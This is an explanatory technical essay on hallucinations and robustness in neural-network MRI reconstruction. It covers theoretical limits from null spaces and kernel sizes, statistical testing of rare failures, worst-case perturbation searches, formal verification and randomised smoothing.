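According to one theorem, if a network has a small error on a finite set of images, such as its training set, there are infinitely many larger collections containing that set on which the network hallucinates with probability at least 1 − q. Here q is the largest probability of drawing an image from the training set. If patients' images almost never match a training image exactly, q is close to zero and the probability of hallucination is close to 1.

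The theorem proves only that such collections exist. They consist of the training images plus others with similar measurements, and the theorem does not show that images of a real hospital's patients form one of them. It does imply that a small training error cannot rule out hallucinations. Adding the test images to the training set does not help, because the theorem holds for any finite set. The theorem also shows that an algorithm given the full collection of realistic images can produce a suitable network for each measurement and avoid these hallucinations. It does not address whether anyone can compute stable networks in practice.

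The other results concern random noise. When a method recovers two objects too well from similar measurements, the harmful perturbations fill small balls in the space of measurements. Noise that can take any value has some chance of falling in such a ball, so the probability of a hallucination is above zero. Gottschling and colleagues conclude that hallucinations "are not rare events", but a probability above zero can still be too small to matter in a billion scans.

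They also prove that some Gaussian noise (noise with a bell-shaped distribution) causes a hallucination with probability as close to 1 as one likes. Its average is small but need not be zero. In a more detailed version of the theorem, the probability approaches 1 when the average already points close to the harmful direction. Such noise resembles a systematic scanner fault more than ordinary noise, which is usually modelled with an average of zero.

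Zero-mean noise made Deep MRI, one of the six networks from the 2020 tests, erase a feature of the image. For AUTOMAP, noise centred on worst-case perturbations computed for a different image caused obvious artefacts. These are single examples, and Genzel and colleagues found that random noise did little damage on average. No one has measured how often such errors occur in hospital scans.

### Separating measured content from added content

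If these errors come from the null space, it should help to examine that part of an image separately. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, show how to isolate it for any linear scanner. They split each image into a measurable part, which a method can recover stably from the data, and a null-space part, which has to come from the prior. They set the boundary by choosing how much noise amplification to tolerate. For the scanner diag(1, 0.01), a limit of 50 puts the right pixel in the null-space part, because recovering it amplifies noise by a factor of 100.

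The measurable and null-space parts each have their own hallucination map. For the measurable part, the map is the difference between the reconstruction and a direct inversion of the data that leaves out patterns needing too much amplification. It can be computed without the true object. For the null-space part, the map is the difference between what the method added and what was really there, so computing it requires the true object and is impossible for a real patient. Enforcing data consistency can correct errors in the measurable part, but null-space errors are a harder problem.

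Bhadra and colleagues tested the hallucination maps on simulated single-coil MRI with threefold acceleration. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 adult brain images and compared it with total variation and with an untrained network similar to ConvDecoder. The test set had 69 adult images and 69 images of children from an epilepsy surgery dataset, recorded on different scanners. The U-Net had fewer null-space errors on the adult images, because the other two methods smoothed away fine structure. It lost this advantage on the children's images. There, within the regions marked by each method's own hallucination maps, the U-Net's images were on average less similar to the truth than the untrained network's.

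In one adult case, all three methods produced the same distinct false structure, which appeared in the processed map of total error but not in the processed hallucination map. Bhadra and colleagues had added noise and phase errors to the test data, which can create false structures independently of the prior. Their definition of hallucinations excludes these structures, although they could mislead a doctor just as easily. The maps are therefore best suited to laboratory work on the causes of errors.

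### False details that fit the data

Iagaru and colleagues look for conditions that can be checked without the true object. They start from a definition of detail transfer. Let x be the true object, d a detail, and η a threshold. A method hallucinates d over a set of possible noise values if:

- x + d is itself a realistic object;
- for every noise value in the set, the output is within η of x + d and at least η away from x;
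- for at least one of these noise values, the output contains x + d exactly.

The detail d can be negative, so a missing tumour counts. If a method returns several images, as a diffusion model does, all of them must be close to x + d. The definition therefore covers a method that gives the same wrong answer every time, but not one that includes a false detail in only some of its images.

From this they derive a limit on what a data-consistent method can invent. Suppose the measurement is y = Ax + e, with noise smaller than ε, and the method returns x + d. Consistency means that A(x + d) is also within ε of y. So Ax and A(x + d) both lie within ε of the same point, and

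‖Ad‖ ≤ 2ε

A consistent method can therefore transfer only details that are nearly invisible in the measurements. For the measurement matrix diag(1, 0.01) with ε = 0.001, it can falsely change the right pixel by at most 0.2 and the left pixel by at most 0.002. With ε = 0.01, it could change the right pixel by its full range.

Within this limit, some false details are unavoidable when a measurement's feasible set has a diameter above zero. If a method is data-consistent and returns a single image, always a realistic one, then for every η smaller than half the diameter, the feasible set contains an object on which the method hallucinates a detail. The half-distance argument applies again, because one image cannot be close to both ends of the feasible set. The same holds for a method that returns only realistic images and whose output hardly changes under noise, even if it is not data-consistent.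 Iagaru and colleagues infer that training a network with added noise, a common way to make it more stable, does not protect against these hallucinations.

They describe the result as a limit on every kind of method, including diffusion models. The half-distance bound on error does apply to all of them, but the theorem about hallucinations does not cover two kinds of output. The first is an unrealistic compromise, such as 0.55 for the right pixel. The second is a set of images that differ by more than η, such as one with the lesion and one without. Neither recovers the lost information, but with the second, the doctor can at least see that the scan does not determine whether the lesion is there.

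### Estimating the limit from real images

The diameter of a feasible set, if known, would serve as a certificate, because a consistent method with realistic outputs cannot transfer a detail larger than the diameter. Iagaru and colleagues estimate it with two algorithms. The first runs the forward model on every image in a dataset and keeps those whose measurements match y within the noise. The second finds the largest distance between any two of the remaining images.

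If this estimate is wrong, it is too small. Adding an image may create a more distant pair but never removes one, so the estimate rises towards the true diameter as the dataset grows. Iagaru and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true diameter, provided the images are independent samples and every kind of realistic object has some chance of appearing.

Half the estimate is therefore a valid lower limit on the worst-case error of any method, provided the assumptions about the noise and about which images are realistic are correct. A certificate requires an upper limit, which a finite dataset does not provide. If 1 patient in 100 has the lesion and a dataset contains 100 patients whose left pixel reads 0.8, there is a 37% chance that none of them has it. The estimated diameter is then 0, although the true one is 0.5. A small estimate may therefore mean either that the scan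 is informative or that the dataset contains no example of the disease.

Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 fastMRI brain slices, converted to single-coil data at eightfold acceleration, for two whose measurements were so similar that noise could explain the difference. They found none. Whole brain images vary too much for near-duplicates to occur by chance, so the automatic search provided no evidence about hallucinations.

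The researchers created pairs of scans by hand. They took a detail from one scan, kept only the part in the null space, which does not affect the measurements, and blended it into another scan. If the result still looks realistic, the measurements cannot be used to determine whether the detail is there. This was the case for added or removed blood vessels, a replaced ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity in the brain) and a pineal cyst. A U-Net reconstructed the altered scans without the alterations, so it would have missed them in a real patient. One tumour-like mass did not meet the condition, because keeping only its null-space part changed its appearance considerably. A method whose reconstructions match the measurements could not have invented that mass in its original form.

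To measure the size of the errors, they replaced the ventricle in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 pairs after filtering. The larger of the U-Net's two errors in each pair was rarely as low as half the distance between the two images, but was of the same order of magnitude. In some cases it exceeded the full distance, which confirms that the estimated diameter is not an upper limit on the error. The filtering removed pairs that the U-Net reconstructed too differently, which biased the test towards pairs that the network could not distinguish. The test also assumed that a brain with a transplanted ventricle is realistic, and no radiologist is reported to have checked this.

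The search worked better on satellite images, where the task was to sharpen Sentinel-2 images from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5 metres. Iagaru and colleagues cut 179 image pairs into more than 160,000 patches, small enough for many to have matching low-resolution versions. A diffusion model's error on these patches came close to the lower limit. Iagaru and colleagues take this as a sign that the model avoids sharp images and predicts values near the centre of the feasible set, which is the unrealistic compromise described above.

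Pasting details into the satellite images showed that it was impossible to tell from the low-resolution image whether certain buildings were in good condition. But removing a group of houses left an unrealistic blur, so a consistent method can be trusted on whether those houses exist. In one example, Iagaru and colleagues had to select 7 of the diffusion model's 11 outputs because the full set did not meet a condition of their theorem.

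Estimating ambiguity from image patches can overstate it, because the search ignores what surrounds each patch. The search can match a patch of forest with a patch of farmland that looks the same at low resolution, even when the surrounding forest makes farmland unlikely there.

### From the worst case to the average

The kernel size depends on the worst pair of objects, which may hardly ever occur. *Average Kernel Sizes* (Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) replaces the largest distance with an average. It takes the distances between the objects that could have produced each measurement and averages over the measurements. Half of this average kernel size is a lower bound on the average error of any method on the same data. The bound follows, as usual, from applying the triangle inequality to each pair of objects and taking the mean.

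Earlier average-case bounds used idealised probability distributions and might not hold when estimated from samples. The new bound holds exactly for a finite dataset, even if the samples are not random. Under further assumptions, including random sampling, it converges to the corresponding value for the whole population. It depends only on the data, the scanner, the noise and the measure of error, so developers can compute it before training. It could help explain why very different methods often reach similar scores on the same benchmark, although similar scores do not prove that the methods have reached the limit. The demonstrations use fluorescence microscopy and Sentinel-2 images.

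Averaging makes the bound more relevant to typical performance but less relevant to safety. If one of 100 patients whose left pixel reads 0.8 has the lesion, two patients picked at random with replacement differ with probability 0.0198, and then by 0.5. The average kernel size is therefore 0.0099, and the bound is half of that, 0.00495. Copying the left pixel gives an average error of 0.005, which almost matches the bound even though this method misses the only lesion. The worst-case bound for the same patients is 0.25, about fifty times larger.

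The worst-case bound is also insufficient for a hospital because it doesn't measure how rare the affected patients are. A regulator would probably want the limit calculated separately for patients with the disease in question. That requires enough examples of the disease to fill the feasible sets.

### Noise, realism and the choice of distance

The worst-case results assume that noise never exceeds a size ε. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so someone has to choose a cut-off, and a large one makes the bounds pessimistic. Suppose each of 16,384 measurements carries random noise of typical size σ. The total noise is then about 128σ (the square root of 16,384 is 128). If ε is set to this value, any detail that changes the measurements by less than 256σ is nearly invisible under the 2ε condition. But random noise is spread over all the measurements and seldom resembles one particular pattern,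 so someone who knew which pattern to look for could easily detect a total change of 10σ. A good statistical test could therefore find some details that are lost according to the bounds. For the same reason, an image can pass a check that the overall mismatch is no larger than the noise, yet contain a false detail that is inconsistent with the measurements.

Iagaru and colleagues did not know what noise level suited their MRI data, so they had to look for the smallest value at which two images became indistinguishable. Errors in the forward model, such as those from patient movement, add to the noise, and a bound that ignores them is too optimistic.

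The set of realistic objects is even harder to specify, because nobody has a complete list of realistic human bodies and datasets have the fewest examples of unusual diseases. If the set leaves out a rare tumour, the kernel size is too small. If it includes every possible brightness for the unmeasured pixel, the kernel size is 1 and the bound shows only that the pixel is unmeasured. Several of the theorems also require the method's output to be realistic, and Iagaru and colleagues acknowledge that no general guarantee exists for detecting unrealistic output.

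The last choice is how to measure distance. A small lesion barely affects a whole-image average, so Iagaru and colleagues measured distance within a selected region, such as the box around the ventricle. This requires knowing which region to examine. Their bounds still hold with this measure, but the proof that the estimate converges does not cover it.

A more clinical distance between two images could, in principle, be 1 if they call for different diagnoses and 0 otherwise, which still satisfies the triangle inequality. If two patients with different diagnoses can produce the same measurement, any method that returns a single image must lead to the wrong diagnosis for at least one of them. Computing this limit would require a dataset with reliable diagnoses and enough patients whose measurements match, and the fastMRI search found no matching pairs.

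## Why can testing not cover every perturbation?

A network's errors can be much larger than the scanner's limits make unavoidable, and nobody can find out how much larger by testing every input. In an image of 320 by 320 pixels with 256 grey levels, no viewer would notice if each pixel changed by at most one level. Each of the 102,400 pixels can move up one level, move down one level or stay the same, which gives 3^102,400 variants, or about 10^48,857. A computer that had tested a billion variants every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^27.

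A method with this many possible inputs can still be tested completely if it is linear, as the inverse Fourier transform is. Its response to a combination of changes is the sum of its responses to each change, so testing the 102,400 pixels one at a time determines its response to every variant. A neural network is not linear, and two changes that are harmless separately may do damage together. Tests on some variants therefore prove nothing about the others unless the tester knows something more about the network.

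### What a run of clean tests establishes

Testers can instead sample cases at random and estimate how often the network fails. If it fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If all n cases pass, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

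Showing that a network fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases requires about 30,000 test cases with no failures, or about 47,000 if one fails. Each case also needs a trustworthy reference image, usually from a full scan, and a rule for what counts as a failure. The fastMRI collection contains 5,847 brain studies. If a network passed on all of them, the result would support only a failure rate below about 1 in 1,950. Developers have also usually used many of those studies for training.

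Like a low average error, a low failure rate can hide failures on rare cases. A network with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could erase every instance of a disease found in 1 patient in 10,000. To show that a network misses fewer than 1% of lesions of some type, a tester needs about 300 patients who have that lesion. If the lesion appears in 1 scan in 1,000, the tester would need about 300,000 unselected scans to find that many patients.

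### Rare findings and repeated patients

Public test sets are far from covering every perturbation. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) reviewed 263 studies and found none that used a dataset curated for acute stroke or bleeding in the brain. Of the 109 studies that named a public dataset, 55 used healthy volunteers or population samples. The reviewers took many of their categories from titles and abstracts, so they may have undercounted good practice.

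fastMRI+, a set of expert labels for fastMRI images, has 7,570 labelled boxes in thirty categories of brain finding, but no category for bleeding. The labelled scans do not include diffusion-weighted images, which doctors use to tell whether a stroke is recent. The closest category is lacunar infarct, a small stroke deep in the brain, with 113 labels on scans of 32 people.

Suppose a network preserved the infarct in all 113 cases. If the cases were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 3%. But images from one person share the same anatomy, scanner and often lesion, so they tend to pass or fail together. If they always do, the effective sample size is the number of people, 32, and the bound is about 9%.

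Statisticians have a standard correction for partial dependence. With m images per patient and a correlation ρ between their results, n images are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 30,000 slices from 1,000 patients and a correlation of 0.5, this gives about 1,900, and the bound weakens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 650. A related precaution is to keep each person's scans out of the test set if any of them were in the training set, as the developers of *BrainDINO* (2026), a general-purpose model for brain MRI, did when they tested it on dementia staging.

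When real examples of a disease are missing, developers can add artificial ones. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) inserted a handmade bright lesion that was absent from the training data. Developers can create as many of these test cases as they want, but the results apply to real lesions only if the network responds to them as it does to artificial ones.

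Even if the test set includes the right diseases, a whole-image score can miss an erased lesion. Mai and colleagues calculated that erasing an infarct of 100 cubic millimetres changes the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common quality score, by about 0.03 decibels if the squared error inside the lesion is 100 times that of the background.

### Why random noise misses a harmful direction

Testers can also add different random noise to the same scan many times. Suppose the network is sensitive to a single pattern of pixel changes in a 320 by 320 image. Random noise spreads over 102,400 independent directions, so typically only 1/√102,400, or 1/320, of its size falls along the harmful pattern. A search for the worst case puts the whole perturbation into that pattern, so random noise would have to be about 320 times larger to do the same damage. More draws barely help, because fewer than one in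 a billion would put more than 2% of the noise's size into the harmful pattern.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this square-root relation for networks that classify images, provided the boundary between classes is nearly flat. They also studied the worst perturbation within a limited, randomly chosen set of directions. If the set has 1% of the dimensions, this perturbation needs to be only about 10 times larger than the overall worst case. So a perturbation can be mostly random and still do harm at a fairly small size.

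Whether this matters in a hospital depends on which disturbances occur there. Genzel and colleagues regard random noise as the more realistic model for common scanners. That is reasonable for electronic noise, and a pattern that such noise practically never produces is no danger to patients. Gottschling and colleagues point out that MRI measurements also contain structured disturbances, for instance from small movements or anatomical differences. These are much harder to model than random noise, and Gottschling and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing robustness to them may be practically impossible. A failure rate measured by sampling only electronic noise therefore does not cover these structured disturbances.

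### Estimating very rare failures

Plain sampling is also slow when failures are rare. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) studied a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties that the network should satisfy, and exact methods had shown that 172 of them could be violated. For 8 of those, ten billion random inputs produced no violation. This result implied only that violations were rarer than about 3 in 10 billion and did not prove the network safe.

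Webb and colleagues found violations of all 172 with a technique called multilevel splitting. It works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and score each by how close it comes to a violation.
2. Keep the worst tenth and copy them until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy at random, rejecting moves that take its score back below the cut-off.
4. Repeat until the cut-off reaches the point of violation.

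Each full round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth. If half the inputs produce a violation after six full rounds, the estimate is 0.5 × 10⁻⁶. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for ten billion plain samples. The technique also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters.

The algorithm needs a score that rises gradually towards failure, because otherwise its early rounds have no basis for selecting inputs closer to failure. For a reconstruction network, the error inside a chosen region might work as the score. The algorithm also stops and reports zero when its estimate falls below a preset threshold, so a report of zero doesn't prove that no failures exist. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs that cause failure may even have a total probability of zero, in which case random draws would never hit them.

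Recent work extends these statistical estimates, although not specifically to reconstruction. *SCARCE* (2026) compares a new rare-event estimator with a close relative of multilevel splitting on handwritten digits, using a million random perturbations per image as the ground truth. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on a network's mean squared error when its inputs change by a given amount. It needs no access to the network's internals, which would suit a commercial scanner, but it bounds only an average error. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses perturbations whose distribution is unknown, and aims for a conservative estimate. The distribution of structured disturbances in MRI is also unknown.

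### What a search for the worst case can prove

If a search finds a perturbation that raises the error to 12%, the worst-case error is at least 12% and could be much higher. This lower bound is enough to refute a claim that the error never exceeds 10%. But a search cannot confirm such a claim, even if it finds no violation, because confirmation requires a proven upper bound on the error.

*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that the common practice of reporting only the most successful search gives a needlessly weak lower bound on the share of vulnerable images. If a tester runs two searches on two images, and each search causes a failure on a different image, the best search has a success rate of only 50%, although both images are vulnerable. With 100 searches and 100 images, the reported figure could be 1% when the true one is 100%. Goodfellow recommends recording the worst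 result for each image across all searches, then averaging over images. The same method works for reconstruction errors.

Testers can also check how well a search finds failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends trying at least 10,000 random perturbations on each example and confirming that they cause failures less often than the directed search does. If they cause failures more often, the search is faulty. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the network so that it is certain to have a failure, then running the same search on the altered version. If the search misses that failure, it is too weak to support a claim about the original network.

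Genzel and colleagues found a consistent gap between worst-case and random perturbations across all their experiments, and took this as indirect evidence that their searches for worst-case perturbations had worked adequately. This is suggestive at best, because a search that always fell short by a similar margin would also produce a consistent gap.

### Covering a region with a grid

A finite number of tests can cover infinitely many inputs if the tester knows the stability constant. Suppose a scanner takes one measurement between 0 and 1, and the constant is at most 5, so no number in the output changes by more than 5 times the change in the measurement. If the tester checks the output at 50 evenly spaced readings (0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99), every possible reading lies within 0.01 of a tested one, and each number in its output is within 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 of a checked value. *A Game-Based Approximate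 Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses this reasoning to obtain guarantees for image classifiers.

The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of measurements. The same spacing requires 50 tests for one measurement, 2,500 for two and nearly 10^17 for ten. A fourfold accelerated scan of 256 by 256 pixels has 16,384 measurements and would require about 10^27,836 tests. A network whose slope changes slowly needs fewer tests, because its output near each tested point is almost a straight line. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses this idea to bound the number of tests, but such bounds still grow exponentially with the number of measurements.

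A smaller stability constant also reduces the number of tests needed. With a constant of 0.1, one test in the middle of the range would cover the whole range, however many measurements there were. But such a method would be almost as useless as the one that produces the same brain image for every patient.

The grid argument also needs an upper bound on the constant, but tests alone give only a lower bound, the largest ratio found so far. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. The paper therefore uses tests to search for pairs of inputs that refute a proposed constant.

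### Stress tests over named factors

Testing on a grid is practical when the tester varies only a few named factors, such as patient motion, a faulty receiver coil, the noise level, the magnet's field strength or a metal implant. The rotation test by Morshuis and colleagues needed only 101 settings, and because image quality changed smoothly, an unexpected failure between two neighboring settings is unlikely. But we can't use this result to predict image quality when a patient coughs.

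The choice of perturbations can decide a test's result. On one of BrainDINO's tasks, all the models tested suffered most from bias fields (a gradual drift in brightness across the image) and Gibbs artefacts (ripples beside sharp edges). A test without those two would have made every model look more robust. *Open World MRI Reconstruction with Bias-Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) varied the sampling pattern and the acceleration factor, and its method came first in 10 of 12 comparisons and second in the other two. Those results support a claim about the patterns and acceleration factors tested, but not about implants.

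Perturbations can also occur together, which increases the number of tests needed. Five factors with five settings each have 3,125 combinations. Changing one factor at a time takes only 21 tests but misses every interaction between factors, such as motion near an implant. Combinatorial testing is a compromise, and *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) applies it to perturbations of network inputs. In the five-factor example, a suitable design covers every pair of settings in 25 tests but leaves most combinations of three untested.

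Some testers instead measure coverage inside the network, for example as the share of its units that the test images activate. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys experiments on how useful such measures are, including whether higher coverage is related to model quality. Even tests that activate every unit would not bound the error, because they may never produce a harmful combination of activations.

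### Testing the image instead of the network

Bafarassat (2026), in *One-Bin Fourier Challenges for Dimension-Free Reconstruction Certification*, avoids having to cover every perturbation by testing each finished image against measurements that the network never received. Withholding a few ordinary frequencies for this test is not enough, because the test can miss an error confined to one frequency. If the scanner left K frequencies unmeasured and the tester checks q of them, the probability of missing such an error is 1 − q/K. In a simulation with 3,266 unmeasured frequencies, Bafarassat added an error at two of them to a network's output, and checks of 16 frequencies missed it 98.9% of the time.

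His alternative is to apply a secret random pattern of phase shifts to the object before measuring a frequency, so that every pixel contributes to every reading. This makes a concentrated error hard to miss, and 16 such checks rejected the same image in 96.9% of trials. When the network itself failed on a checkerboard unlike its training images, the checks rejected its output 97.9% of the time.

These results come from simulations, and conventional MRI scanners cannot apply the phase patterns. Sixteen checks are a quick screen, whereas a proved guarantee with 90% confidence took about 1,160 checks in a noisier example. The test also measures the total error in the image, so the error from a missing lesion could be too small to trigger a rejection.

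## Can formal verification prove a bound for a reconstruction network?

Formal verification can prove a bound for infinitely many inputs at once, and researchers have done so for small image reconstruction networks. They do not yet appear to have published proofs for networks as large as those used in MRI research, and a proof covers only a property that someone has managed to write as a formula.

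A verifier receives a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. For a reconstruction network, the inputs could be all measurements within ε of a particular scan, and the property could be that no pixel changes by more than 0.05. The verifier returns a counterexample (an input in the set whose output breaks the property), a proof that none exists, or no answer. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier always reaches a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is faster but may give no answer even when the property is true.

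### Exact search

Many networks combine weighted sums with a function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If we fix which ReLUs receive positive numbers, the network becomes linear, and linear programming can quickly decide whether that case contains a counterexample to the bound. An exact verifier works through the cases. Fifty ReLUs whose inputs could be positive or negative give 2^50 cases, or about 10^15, although a good verifier rules out many of them together.

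Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known algorithm quickly finds one or rules one out for every network. The problem is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. For example, the condition "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1. ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 in all others. Subtracting one such term per condition from 1 gives an output that equals 1 only if every condition holds. A second output can add up a − ReLU(2a − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only if each variable is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0 could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

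*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built this way, which help catch faulty verifiers because the right answers are known.

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, so practical problems can be much easier. The competition still uses a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks from the 2017 work, each with 300 ReLU units and 5 inputs. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems under a limit of about two minutes per problem.

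### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is much faster than exact search. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take, layer by layer.

Suppose a network computes the difference between two pixels, |y₁ − y₂|, and each pixel can lie anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1]. The true maximum is 0.2. A ReLU network can write the absolute value as

|y₁ − y₂| = ReLU(y₁ − y₂) + ReLU(y₂ − y₁)

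Both differences lie in [−0.2, 0.2], so each ReLU returns a value in [0, 0.2]. The method adds the two upper limits to get an upper bound of 0.4. This bound is valid but twice the true maximum, because the method does not account for the fact that the two ReLUs can never both be positive.

Interval bounds can loosen exponentially with depth. Suppose a and b each lie in [−0.1, 0.1], and a layer replaces them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Applying the layer twice restores the original a and b, so the true range is still [−0.1, 0.1] after any even number of layers. But the interval method multiplies its range by √2 at every layer, giving [−0.2, 0.2] after two layers and about [−102, 102] after twenty, which is useless for an image with brightness between 0 and 1.

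### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

Verifiers in the CROWN family track how the values inside a network depend on each other. If the input z of a ReLU can lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, the ReLU's graph lies below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and above any line αz with α between 0 and 1. The verifier replaces each such ReLU with these two lines and traces the resulting formulas back to the network's inputs.

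In the two-pixel example, let z = y₁ − y₂. The upper lines are

ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.1

ReLU(−z) ≤ −0.5z + 0.1

When the verifier adds them, z cancels and the bound is 0.2, which is exact. The method's bounds are usually looser. At z = 0, the upper line allows 0.1 where the ReLU returns 0, and such gaps accumulate over many layers. A version called α-CROWN narrows them by adjusting the slope α of each lower line.

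If the bound is still too loose, the verifier can pick an undecided ReLU and split the problem into z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. The ReLU is exactly linear in each half, so both halves have tighter bounds. The verifier discards any half in which it has proved the property and splits the others again. This method, called branch and bound, checks as many cases as exact search in the worst case, but often a few splits are enough. α,β-CROWN, which runs most of these computations on graphics processors, won both tracks of the 2026 competition.

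### Multiplying layer norms

Another approach bounds the stability constant of the whole network. The norm of a layer is the most by which it can stretch a change in its input. A change that passes through L layers can grow by at most the product of their norms:

K ≤ K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L

A ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. This calculation takes little compute, and its result holds for every possible scan, whereas interval and CROWN bounds usually hold only for scans close to a particular one.

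The product is loose because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. In the two-pixel example, the layer that computes the two differences has norm 2 and the layer that adds them has norm √2, so the product is 2.8, while the true constant is 1.4. For pixels in [−0.1, 0.1], the product again gives a maximum of 0.4, when the true maximum is 0.2.

The bound grows quickly for unrolled networks. Each round adds the output of a small network to the current image, so even if the small network has a constant of only 1 and the physics step stretches nothing, the bound allows a change to double in every round, or grow by a factor of 4,096 over 12 rounds. Developers can keep the product of the constants small by training or designing the layers for it, as the next section describes.

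### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's internals, so it can in principle handle a network of any size. It was first a method for classifiers. The computer adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that if an answer has probability p, then after any perturbation of size ε its probability is still at least

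Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.99 and ε = σ, this gives 0.91, so the answer cannot change. The formula works because a small perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds largely overlap.

A reconstruction network rarely produces the same image twice, so no image is the most common. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the output images. Suppose a ball of radius R around this centre still holds more than half of the outputs after any perturbation of size ε. The smallest ball that contains at least half of the perturbed input's outputs then has a radius of at most R. The two balls must share an image, because one holds more than half of these outputs and the other holds at least half. By the triangle inequality, their centres are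 at most 2R apart, so the smoothed image moves by at most 2R.

Finding the exact centre can be very slow, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled image with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the bound to 3R. R must also be large enough to allow for the perturbation. With their settings, if ε is twice σ, the ball must contain about 98% of the outputs before the perturbation to guarantee that it contains 55% afterwards, so R depends on nearly the worst of the noisy outputs.

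The resulting certificate relies on random samples, so it holds with 99% confidence rather than certainty. Each image needed 10,000 samples to compute a smoothed output and a million to certify it, which took one to three minutes on one graphics processor. The reconstruction test used simple networks to recover handwritten digits and small colour photographs from 256 random measurements. The same number of runs would take longer with a larger network. At 0.1 seconds per reconstruction, a million would take about 28 hours.

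The loss of accuracy is harder to judge. The smoothed image differed more from the original network's image as the perturbation covered grew, but the difference stayed well below the certified bound. Kumar and Goldstein put little emphasis on the quality of the underlying networks, so their result does not show how much diagnostic detail an MRI reconstruction would lose. They also measured distance by total variation, under which two images count as identical if one is uniformly brighter than the other.

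The certificate applies only to the smoothed method, so a manufacturer would have to sell that version instead of the original network. The smoothed version can also hide disagreement among the samples. If 60% of the noisy copies lead to nearly identical images without a lesion and 40% lead to images with one, the smoothed image will normally show no lesion.

In experiments, *SMUG* (2023) found that smoothing the whole network was ineffective for MoDL, an unrolled MRI network that alternates a learned denoiser with a correction towards the measurements. The paper proposed smoothing only the denoiser. In each round, the computer adds noise to several copies of the current image, denoises them all and averages the results before the correction. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)*, extended this method to VarNet and another unrolled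 network. They reported that it resisted worst-case perturbations, random noise and changes in the acceleration factor better than smoothing the whole network did. Because averaging can blur an image, they also added a version that learns how much weight to give each copy.

Liang and colleagues analyse the conditions under which their method is robust, but their experiments use a search to find worst-case perturbations, which can underestimate the true worst case. Smoothing the denoiser also gives up the guarantee for the full reconstruction, because the smoothing formula covers only the function that receives the noise. Bounding the change in the final image requires tracking the perturbation's effect through every round of the reconstruction.

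### How large a network can verifiers handle?

VNN-COMP is the best yearly measure of progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 regular sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 11 teams and 24 regular sets. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

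Most of these problems concern classifiers or controllers, which have few outputs. The table compares some of them with an image decoder that researchers verified in 2026 and with VarNet, a research network closer to clinical designs.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Subject of the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Recommended turn |
| Image decoder (largest version) | 143,400 | 512 | Average pixel error |
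| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Label of a small photograph |
| Image generator with a checking network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | Distance to a vehicle |
| VGG-16 classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | Label of a photograph |
| VarNet, full size | About 30 million | About 768,000 | 102,400 pixels |

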